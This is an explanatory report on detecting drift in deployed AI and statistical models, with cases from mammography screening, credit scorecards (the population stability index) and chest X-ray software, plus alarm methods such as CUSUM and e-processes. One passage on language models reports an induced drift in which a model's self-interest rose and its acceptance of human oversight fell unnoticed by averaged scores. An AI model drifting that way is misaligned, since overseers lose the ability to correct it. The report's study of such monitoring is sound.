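# Drift detection and re-baselining of adaptive models against a reference

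## What drift, a reference and re-baselining are

Drift detection means checking whether an AI system in use still works as it did when its makers tested it. The check compares the system with a reference, or baseline, which can be a batch of old data, an old copy of the model or a recorded score. Re-baselining means replacing that reference with a newer one. Banks, hospitals and AI developers all do some version of this because test results go out of date. This can happen because somebody has changed the model or because the world has changed since the tests.

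In the following case, the model stayed the same and only the conditions around it changed. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a Google system that scores mammograms and recalls a woman for further examination when her score passes a cutoff. On images of 115,973 women from five British screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, the system recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. In late 2023 the team ran the same system at two London services as a shadow deployment, meaning that it read real mammograms but its output did not affect anyone's care. After about two weeks its recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers at those services were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%.

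The system still separated cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random cancer case above a random healthy one) of 0.98 in both periods. The problem was the cutoff, which the team had chosen using images about eight years older. Newer scanners were one likely cause, because even in the old data the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. The team could not wait years for cancer outcomes, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in and reset the cutoff on the new images. That brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10%.

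### Four kinds of drift

Here x is an input (a mammogram, a loan application, a question to a chatbot) and y is the correct output or eventual outcome. At any time, the cases that reach a system follow some joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) P(y given x). Either factor can change, and so can the system's own answers.

| Type | What changes | Example | Visible without outcome labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
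| Data drift | P(x) | New scanners produce different-looking images | Yes |
| Label shift | P(y), while P(x given y) stays the same | An outbreak brings more pneumonia, with the usual signs on X-rays | Yes, if P(x given y) really is unchanged |
| Concept drift | P(y given x) | Borrowers with the same applications default more often | No, unless the inputs move as well |
| Behavioral drift | P(answer given x) | An updated chatbot refuses fewer dangerous requests | Yes, by putting the same inputs to both versions |

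The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "virtual drift" as another name for data drift and "real drift" as another name for concept drift. The types overlap, because a label shift usually changes P(y given x) as well. For example, when an outbreak makes pneumonia more common, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia.

An outcome label records what y turned out to be, and in many fields it arrives late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the delay as 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Until then, a monitor has only the model's inputs and outputs. If P(x) and the model both stay the same, every statistic computed from those inputs and outputs keeps the same distribution, even if y changes. Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending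 Club by altering the outcomes and leaving the applications alone, and none of the four label-free monitors changed at all. The test confirms what the logic already implies, which is that no statistic computed only from inputs and outputs can detect a change in outcomes alone.

Label shift is more tractable. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that if P(x given y) is constant, and the classifier is at least somewhat informative, the share of each predicted label moves exactly when the share of true labels does. For a yes-or-no classifier the relation is

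share flagged = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × P(y = 1),

where sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Anyone who knows the two error rates from old labeled data can solve for the current P(y = 1).

The mammography figures show how wrong the formula can be when its assumption is false. In the old data the system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a false-positive rate of 0.057. With those values and the recall rates from London, the formula gives a cancer rate of about 12% at one service and 14% at the other. The rate in the old data was 1.7%, counting cancers found up to 39 months later. Screening in London found cancer in about 0.8% of the women, much the same share as screening had found in the old data. The formula overestimated the cancer rate because the images had changed, and P(x given y) had changed with them.

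Data drift is easy to detect but hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a faulty table join may have filled the activity column with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to leave than before. The researchers simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) without current labels, by reweighting old labeled cases until their inputs resembled the new ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behavior had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that the model's performance was unchanged would have given a smaller error, 0.09.

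Behavioral drift is a change in how the system itself behaves, so a model that nobody alters cannot show it. Language models change often, however. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, providers update them under the same name and businesses fine-tune them (train them further) for special tasks. A change made for one purpose can alter behavior elsewhere. To measure drift, a team picks a behavior, gives the same prompts to two versions and compares how often each shows that behavior. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call the difference a behavioral shift when it exceeds a chosen threshold. In their made-up example, three successive versions of a medical chatbot advise urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of ten percentage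 points, only the last update counts as a shift. This method needs no outcome labels, but a person or a program has to grade the answers, and graders make mistakes.

### What to compare with

A data sample is the usual reference for data drift. Leest and colleagues use either held-out test data or data from an earlier period in which the model performed acceptably. To detect behavioral drift, a team needs a frozen reference model, an earlier version kept unchanged so that it can process the same inputs as the current one. A recorded performance level, such as the error rate at approval, is the easiest reference to keep but the least informative, because a team cannot tell from a fall below that level what caused it.

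A team also has to decide how old its reference should be. It can fix the reference at first approval, update it to the last approved version each time, or use a rolling window such as the past three months. A fixed reference becomes outdated. In Solozobov's loan data, which cover eleven years, ordinary change in the lending market eventually pushed the combined severity score to its ceiling, where it no longer separated added damage from the effects of time. A moving reference can hide a gradual decline. Under the chatbot rule above, which compares each version with the one just before it, four successive falls of nine points would never count as a shift, though they total 36 points. This problem, called baseline creep, is why the US medical-device regulator, the FDA, recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the last modified version.

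### Splitting a change in performance

Suppose that labels do arrive and performance has changed. Was it the model or the world? Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of model f on one case, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f at time t is its expected loss on that day's data:

R_t(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_t.

At approval the model is f_0 and its risk is R_0(f_0). By day t the developers have updated it to f_t. A performance dashboard displays the total change, R_t(f_t) − R_0(f_0), in which both the model and the data differ between the two terms. Now add and subtract R_t(f_0), the risk of the original model on today's data:

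R_t(f_t) − R_0(f_0) = [R_t(f_t) − R_t(f_0)] + [R_t(f_0) − R_0(f_0)].

The bracket containing f_t compares two models on the same data, so it gives the effect of changing the model. The other bracket compares one unchanged model on the old and new data, so it gives the effect of changes in the world. Computing R_t(f_0) requires keeping the old model runnable.

Suppose a model made errors in 10% of cases at approval, and a year and several updates later its error rate is 11%. If the original version, kept unchanged, now makes errors in 16% of cases, then harder cases have raised the error rate by 6 points and the updates have lowered it by 5. If the original now makes errors in only 8% of cases, then easier cases have lowered the error rate by 2 points and the updates have raised it by 3. The updated model's error rate is 11% in both situations, but in the second the developers should bring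 back the original version.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from FDA researchers, applies the same split to medical software that its makers update in steps. It uses scores, where higher is better, and takes the previous version as the reference. "Learning" is the new model's score minus the old model's, both on the new data. "Potential" is how far the old model's score drops from the old data to the new. The total change in score is learning minus potential. The researchers tested this on X-ray classifiers that they retrained four times as the mix of patients and equipment shifted. In one run, the score was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, so the good result owed more to easier images than to a better model. In another, they froze all but the last layer of the network, and performance fell because learning was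 smaller than potential at every step.

The comparison with the frozen model needs no extra labels, because both models can be scored on the same outcomes. It assumes that today's data would have been the same whichever model was in use, which is false when, for instance, doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent what it predicted. The result may differ if the two models are compared on old data instead, because an update can improve performance on new cases and worsen it on old ones. Today's data are the natural choice for deciding which model to run today. Burgon and colleagues measure performance on earlier datasets separately, as "retention".

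*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) further splits the effect of the changed world into parts due to data drift and to concept drift. It does this by comparing the model's old and new error rates on the kinds of input that occur in both periods.

### Alarms, power and what a test can miss

All of these quantities are estimates from samples, and samples vary. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether a difference is too large for that variation to explain. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm when the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true.

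With enough data, though, a test of whether anything has changed will raise an alarm over trivial differences. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for data drift was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore tests for a significant rise in risk and ignores harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on that method. Its null hypothesis is that the average risk since deployment has never exceeded R_0 by more than a chosen tolerance. The alarm goes off when a cautious low estimate of the average risk exceeds a cautious high estimate of R_0 plus the tolerance.

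A false alarm is an alert when nothing relevant has changed. Monitoring makes false alarms more likely than a single test does because it repeats the test. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each independent daily check, the average run length before one occurs is 20 days, and the chance of at least one within 30 days is 79%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 5%. However, their method can be slow to detect a change because it averages risk from the first day of deployment. After 100 good days, a sudden rise in risk of 0.10 takes another 26 days to lift the average by more than 0.02, even with perfect measurement.

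Power is the probability that a test raises the alarm when a change of a given size is real. The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. A result of "no change detected" means little unless the minimum detectable change is known. Halving it generally takes four times as many independent cases. In a worked example for language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates that sampling ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. It falls by less than half because sampling more answers to the same questions does not reduce the variation between questions.

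Suppose a chatbot starts to give dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand, having never done so before. If each such conversation counts as a loss of 1, average risk rises by 0.001. That is one seventy-fifth of a minimum detectable change of 7.5 points, and a monitor with a tolerance of 0.02 would let it pass even with unlimited data. A change can also disappear when a team averages over many kinds of behavior. In a preliminary run, Kaplan deliberately induced drift in a model and scored it on seven dimensions of alignment (roughly, good conduct). Two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move. Most drift monitors track averages, so they may miss a rare but dangerous change.

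## Credit scorecards and the population stability index

A credit scorecard gives a loan applicant points for facts such as income and number of credit cards, and the lender converts the total score into an estimated chance of default. Default usually means three missed payments within twelve months. Lenders build scorecards from past customers whose outcomes they know, then use them for years. While a lender waits to see which new customers default, it can check whether this year's applicants resemble the customers it used to build the scorecard. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) surveys the measures that banks use for this. Applicants may change because the economy has changed. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that they may also change because the lender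 has changed its strategy or policies.

The lender divides the scores into bands and records what share of the development sample fell into each. Those shares are the reference. At each review it works out the shares again for recent applicants, and it can do the same for single attributes such as income. The usual way to compare the two sets of shares is the population stability index, or PSI. If q_j is the reference share in band j and p_j is the current share, then

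PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j).

The two factors always have the same sign, so every band whose share has changed adds a positive amount. Here is a made-up example in which applicants have moved toward the lower, riskier scores:

| Score band | Reference share q | Current share p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 580–619 | 20% | 24% | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
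| 620–659 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 660–699 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 700 and over | 20% | 11% | −0.09 | −0.598 | 0.054 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.116 |

The formula comes from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j), measures how far p differs from q, but it generally gives a different answer when p and q trade places. Multiplying out the brackets in the PSI gives

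Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j) + Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p),

so the PSI is the sum of the divergences in both directions. In the example they are 0.056 and 0.060.

The index measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the default rates in the five bands are 12%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 1%. The shift in the table then raises the expected default rate from 5.2% to 6.5%. If the applicants had moved the other way, with 11% in the lowest band and 30% in the highest, the expected rate would have fallen to just under 4%, and the PSI would still be 0.116. Tom (2022) observes in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that the index treats every variable as a set of unordered categories.

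The index also does not distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how the lender measures them. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries. A new lender enters the market and makes an enquiry on the whole population for a marketing campaign, so everybody looks riskier, though nobody has become less likely to repay.

### Where the cut-offs come from

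By custom, practitioners take no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is from 0.10 to 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is higher. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the cut-offs and the name of the index to a 1994 textbook by E. M. Lewis, *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis proposed the numbers in an example and did not derive them from a tolerable rate of false alarms or a tolerable loss of accuracy.

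Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, give different cut-offs, 0.02 and 0.10. They would recalibrate the model in the example above, whereas Lewis would only have investigated it. They also prove that the PSI has the same formula as "information value", a measure that lenders use to choose attributes for a scorecard by comparing good borrowers with bad ones. The customary cut-offs for information value include 0.02 and 0.10, so the two conventions may have been confused.

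### How much the index moves by chance

Even if nothing has changed, two samples of applicants will not have exactly the same shares in each band. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out how large the PSI will be from this cause alone. Let n be the number of cases in the reference sample, m the number in the current one and r the number of bins (score bands or other categories). With no drift and reasonably large samples,

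nm/(n + m) · PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The reason is that ln(p/q) is close to (p − q)/q when p and q are close, which makes the PSI approximately Σ (p_j − q_j)² / q_j. That is the form of Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of whether counts differ by more than chance.

A chi-squared variable with r − 1 degrees of freedom has a mean of r − 1, so with no drift the PSI averages about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins, the approximation gives these values:

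| Cases in each sample | Average PSI with no drift | Chance that it exceeds 0.10 | PSI needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.338 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | practically zero | 0.00034 |

With 200 cases in each sample, the factor nm/(n + m) is 100, so a PSI of 0.10 corresponds to a chi-squared value of 10. A chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 10 about 35% of the time. A lender with samples of this size who follows the customary rule will therefore investigate after about a third of reviews even when the population has not changed.

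Samples this small do occur in practice. Potgieter and colleagues applied the index to data from a large South African financial company, including a portfolio of 50 borrowers in five risk categories. The counts were 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 at one point and 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14 at another. The second set has one borrower fewer in the first category and one more in the next, but the PSI rose from 0.227 to 0.310, so a lender using the index would investigate the model in the first case and rebuild it in the second.

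The formula above allows for chance variation in both samples. If the reference is so large that its shares are practically exact, the factor nm/(n + m) becomes m. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, warns against using m when the reference is a modest sample. With five categories and equal samples, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

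Replacing the fixed cut-off with a significance test creates the opposite problem in large samples, because the test flags differences too small to justify rebuilding a scorecard. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which men make up 50% of a development sample of 100,000 and 50.5% of a later sample of the same size. The PSI is 0.0001. They treated the development shares as exact and found a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large only 0.15% of the time. With the two-sample formula the p-value is 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level. A bank that rescores millions of customers a month will regularly find differences like this.

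Potgieter and colleagues also criticize the fixed cut-offs for missing real changes in large samples. In their simulations with ten categories and a true index of 0.10, the observed index had a 55% chance of exceeding 0.25 with 50 borrowers and a 0.03% chance with 500. But the larger sample gives the more accurate result, because the true index is below 0.25. The 0.25 cut-off may still be too lenient, which a lender can judge only by working out how a given shift would affect its losses.

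### Power and sample size

A lender also needs to know how many cases it takes to detect a change that matters. Ba extends the theory to this question. For a reference sample of n cases and a true Kullback–Leibler divergence D, Ba's formula for the required number of new cases is

m ≥ c² n V₂ / (n D² − c² V₁),

where V₁ and V₂ measure the random variation that the reference and the new sample contribute, and c is 2.80 for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For the shift in the score-band example, it gives 563 applicants in each sample. If the reference has fewer than about 275 cases, the denominator is negative, and no number of new applicants is enough.

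That formula applies to the estimated divergence divided by its standard error, which Ba says is not a valid test of whether drift has occurred. Ba recommends the G-test instead, which compares the counts in each category with those expected if both samples came from one population. With no drift, it follows the same chi-squared distribution as the rescaled PSI. Ba also gives its approximate distribution under drift, which implies that about 210 applicants in each sample would be enough in the example. The G-test has less of an advantage in Ba's simulations, but their results do not fit this theory. With five categories, 1,000 cases in each sample and a divergence of 0.02, the G-test's power is 69% in the simulations and about 96% in theory.

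Sudjianto and Burakov propose a different test, which divides the PSI by a standard error and treats the result as a normal variable with mean zero when there is no drift. This cannot be right, because the PSI is never negative. With ten bins and no drift, their statistic is approximately the square root of a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom, so it would exceed 1.645, the usual one-sided 5% cut-off, about 97% of the time.

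### Rare categories, empty bins and the choice of bins

Suppose that one category of application, perhaps one typical of a fraud ring, grows from 0.01% of the total to 0.1%. Its contribution to the PSI is

(0.001 − 0.0001) × ln(10) = 0.0021.

A tenfold increase in the rare category therefore adds about 0.0021 to the PSI, or about a fiftieth of the lower cut-off. The contribution is small because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the tenfold ratio by the change in share, which is tiny. To bring the PSI to 0.10 on its own, the category would have to grow to about 1.9% of applications, or 190 times its original share. More data would make the estimate of 0.0021 more precise but not larger. How much data it takes to detect rare events is a separate problem, covered later.

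In practice the contribution may be smaller still, because most lenders would not give such a category its own bin. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes the usual procedure for a continuous variable as forming about ten bins that each hold roughly 10% of the reference data. If the rare applications fall into one of these bins, the tenfold increase raises that bin's share from 10% to 10.09% and adds less than 0.00001 to the index.

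Merging bins never raises the PSI. In the score-band example, combining the bottom three bands into one and the top two into another lowers it from 0.116 to 0.090, below the cut-off for an investigation. Using more bins preserves more detail but also raises the average PSI that arises by chance. Because the choice of bins partly determines whether there is an alarm, a lender should choose them before looking at the new data.

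The PSI cannot be computed if a bin has no cases in one of the samples, because the formula then requires the logarithm of zero or division by zero. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports that the PSI was computable in only four of 1,800 simulated comparisons in which software chose the bins. The paper proposes spreading one extra case across the bins before taking logarithms.

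Potgieter and colleagues use a version of the PSI that leaves out any bin with no current cases, which can give absurd results. Suppose the reference has ten equal bins, and one shrinks from 10% to 0.1% while the other nine grow equally. The PSI is 0.47, well above the cut-off for rebuilding the model. If the bin disappears completely, its term drops out of the sum and the PSI falls to 0.01.

### Other measures

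The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem of empty bins by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a), with a = (p + q)/2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Sudjianto and Burakov still prefer the PSI for monitoring because it reacts more strongly to large changes, and they consider a missed change worse than a false alarm. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to one eighth of the PSI, so a test that allows for this scale will give practically the same result with either measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not help with rare categories either, since the tenfold increase above adds only 0.0002 to it.

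The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Unlike the PSI, it depends on the order of the bands, so it does not suit unordered categories, such as whether somebody applied online, by phone or at a branch. When used as a significance test, it also flags trivial changes in large samples. Potgieter and colleagues made six comparisons on a South African portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, and the test signaled a serious change in all six.

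They propose testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance set in advance. This is sensible, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. It is about 4 percentage points per category for 50 borrowers in five categories, and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty. At one point in the larger portfolio, no category had moved by more than 0.72 points and the PSI was 0.0045, but their method still signaled that the bank should rebuild the model. A bank that wants to ignore small changes in a large portfolio would have to choose the tolerance on business grounds instead.

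du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap Σ min(p_j, q_j). In the score-band example it is 86%, so 14% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the reference shares. They also review a measure that does react to rare categories, the largest relative change in any one of them, |p_j − q_j| / q_j. For the tenfold increase it equals 9, however common the other categories are. The drawback is that rare categories also vary the most by chance. If a lender expects one application of a certain kind among 10,000, it will receive two or more about 26% of the time, and the measure will then show an increase of at least 100%.

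### The case for keeping the PSI

Lenders still use the PSI despite these criticisms, partly because it is simple. A lender needs only two columns of percentages to compute it, and can see which bands contributed most. Sudjianto and Burakov also point to decades of experience with what its values mean for a business. Unlike a p-value, the index estimates the size of a change, so a bank can compare portfolios of very different sizes on one scale.

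This last argument holds only if the portfolios use similar bins and have enough cases. With ten bins and 10,000 cases in each sample, chance contributes about 0.002 to the PSI on average, so a PSI of 0.10 reflects a real shift. With 200 cases in each sample, chance contributes about 0.09, so the same PSI is almost no evidence of a shift. Lenders could keep the familiar scale and report the average contribution from chance beside it.

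A high PSI is easier to defend as a reason to investigate than as proof that the model has failed. Yurdakul describes it as something that may lead a bank to investigate internally. A marketing campaign that brings in safer customers, for example, can raise the index even though the scorecard may need no repair. A low PSI is weaker evidence, because concept drift can leave the index unchanged. The PSI therefore cannot replace a comparison of predicted and actual defaults once the outcomes are known.

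### What US bank regulators expect

For fifteen years the main US text on monitoring bank models was a 2011 guidance letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions may have changed. If it does not, the bank may need to adjust or redevelop it. The frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the kind of model, its importance and the availability of new data. The passage on monitoring does not prescribe the PSI or any numerical cut-off.

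The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The accompanying OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

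The guidance covers conventional scorecards and other AI models, but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It says banks should still decide on suitable controls for these. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions, with a section on performance monitoring. According to Newsroom America, the framework is a resource for examiners and does not create new expectations for banks.

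## Chest X-ray software and the choice of alarm threshold

Like lenders, hospitals that use AI to read X-rays often have to monitor it without knowing the correct answers, and someone has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, describe a monitor called MMC+ and a way to set its threshold in advance. They tested it on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from 60,062 adults at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021, a period that includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

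The monitored software was a neural network that detects nine findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The team trained it on images from July to September 2019, took October to December as the reference period and ran the monitor on the following 18 months. To measure the network's accuracy, they used a language model to extract the correct findings from the radiologists' reports. The monitor itself needs these labels only for the reference period.

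### What MMC+ measures

Each day, MMC+ compares the last 30 days of X-rays with the reference. It computes a distance between the two distributions for the metadata (such as the direction of the X-ray beam), for the appearance of the images, which a separate fixed network summarizes in 1,024 numbers, and for the nine probabilities that the monitored software gives.

MMC+ then subtracts an estimate of the distance that chance alone would produce. It draws two random subsets U and V from the reference, each as large as the current window W, and computes

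d = D(U, W) − D(U, V),

where D is the distance. It averages d over 20 such draws. It then subtracts the mean of the distances found for 30-day windows inside the reference period, and divides by their standard deviation. The final score is a weighted average of the results, with equal weight on metadata, appearance and outputs. A score of 0 is typical of the reference period.

The reference period contains no drift by definition, so the team had no examples of drift from which to set an alarm threshold. They used Cantelli's inequality, by which the chance of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²) for any distribution with a finite variance. Setting this bound to 1% gives k = √99 ≈ 9.95, which they rounded to 10.

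This threshold follows from a stated false-alarm rate, unlike the customary PSI cut-offs. It is very cautious, since 2.33 standard deviations would be enough for a normal distribution. It also assumes that the mean and standard deviation are right, which is doubtful here because three months contain only three separate 30-day windows and cannot show how much the images vary between seasons.

### How well the threshold worked

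Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on March 10, 2020. The score rose quickly from the middle of the month but, judging by the counts of missed windows, did not pass 10 until 27 days after the declaration. Part of the delay came from the 30-day window, which at first held mostly older images. The score then stayed above 10 until the data ended.

None of the 234 daily windows before the emergency raised a false alarm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 70 of them date from 2020. The rest date from 2019, many from the same months that the team used to set the scale.

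A change in the images matters only if it affects diagnosis. The team therefore counted how often the network's AUC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference mean:

| Finding | Stable when MMC+ was below 10 | Stable when MMC+ was 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
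| Other pleural findings | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Edema | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Support devices | 100% | 83.6% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 88.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

In Merkow and colleagues' own figures, performance for enlarged hearts was unstable in 29% of windows below the threshold, although they write that performance there was consistently stable. Some of these unstable windows may be from the 27 days before the alarm. The threshold separates stable from unstable performance well for some findings and hardly at all for edema. For pneumothorax, the AUC had varied so much in the reference period that no later value counted as unstable.

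"Unstable" does not always mean worse, either. Detection of lung opacity improved from May 2020, while detection of enlarged hearts deteriorated. In the metadata, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% by the middle of 2020, which may explain these changes. The heart looks larger in such images because it is farther from the detector. An alarm from MMC+, like a high PSI, is therefore only a reason to investigate, in this case by checking the software against fresh labels.

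The team also tried re-baselining. On January 1, 2021, they replaced the reference with data from October to December 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. They intend this for use after an audit has brought performance back to an acceptable level. In this experiment, nobody had repaired the network and it still detected enlarged hearts poorly, so a hospital that re-baselined without an audit would no longer have been alerted to the problem.

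The study covers one hospital and one event, which was large enough to notice without a monitor. It does not show how MMC+ would handle a small or gradual change.

### Adding up evidence from day to day

MMC+ judges each window separately, so a modest change that persists may never reach the threshold. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory inspection. Let z_t be a daily measurement, such as an error rate, in standard deviations above its reference mean. The running total is

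S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that one wants to detect. Subtracting it makes the total tend to fall when nothing has changed, and the reset at zero prevents a long good period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm. Here is an example with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Day | z | z − k | Running total S |
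|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single day is more than two standard deviations above the mean, but five high days in a row are enough.

Raising h lengthens the average run length before a false alarm, and also the delay before a real one. For independent, normally distributed measurements and k = 0.5, the averages are approximately:

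| Limit h | Days to a false alarm | Days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

Each step up in h adds two days of delay and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. A rule that raises an alarm on any single day above 3.07 standard deviations also runs for about 930 days before a false alarm, but it takes 52 days on average to detect the same shift. The single-day rule is better only for large jumps, such as a shift of four standard deviations, which it detects in 1.2 days on average, compared with two for CUSUM.

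These figures depend on an accurate reference. If the true mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above the estimate, the 930 days fall to about 140. The figures also require independent measurements, so they would not apply to MMC+ scores, whose consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days.

CUSUM needs a fixed reference mean. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, finds its own. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as errors, and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

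ε = √[(1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)], where n = n₀ + n₁,

it drops the older part. Here δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 1,000 values on each side and δ = 0.05, the error rate has to change by about 11 percentage points.

While nothing changes, ADWIN's window grows and the comparison becomes more sensitive. After a change, ADWIN in effect re-baselines automatically. This suits a system that should adapt to new conditions, but it allows baseline creep unless the team also keeps the original reference.

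### Tests that allow for repeated looks

An e-process lets a team check a model as often as it likes without the extra false alarms that come from repeating an ordinary test. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has become worse, at odds that give no expected profit if the model has not become worse.

Suppose the acceptable error rate is 5% and the gambler bets on 10%. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. At an error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such wealth ever reaching 1/δ dollars is at most δ, a result now called Ville's inequality. A team that raises the alarm at $20 can therefore check after every case, for as long as it likes, with at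 most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the error rate is 10% from the beginning, the alarm takes about 145 cases. But if the model first works properly for 1,000 cases, the gambler loses nearly everything and then needs about 950 cases to recover and reach $20. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test does. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, cites a classic result that the average run length before a false alarm is then at least 1/δ. This guarantee is weaker, since a false alarm will usually come eventually. Guaranteeing an average of at least 1,000 cases between false alarms requires a threshold of $1,000 for each test.

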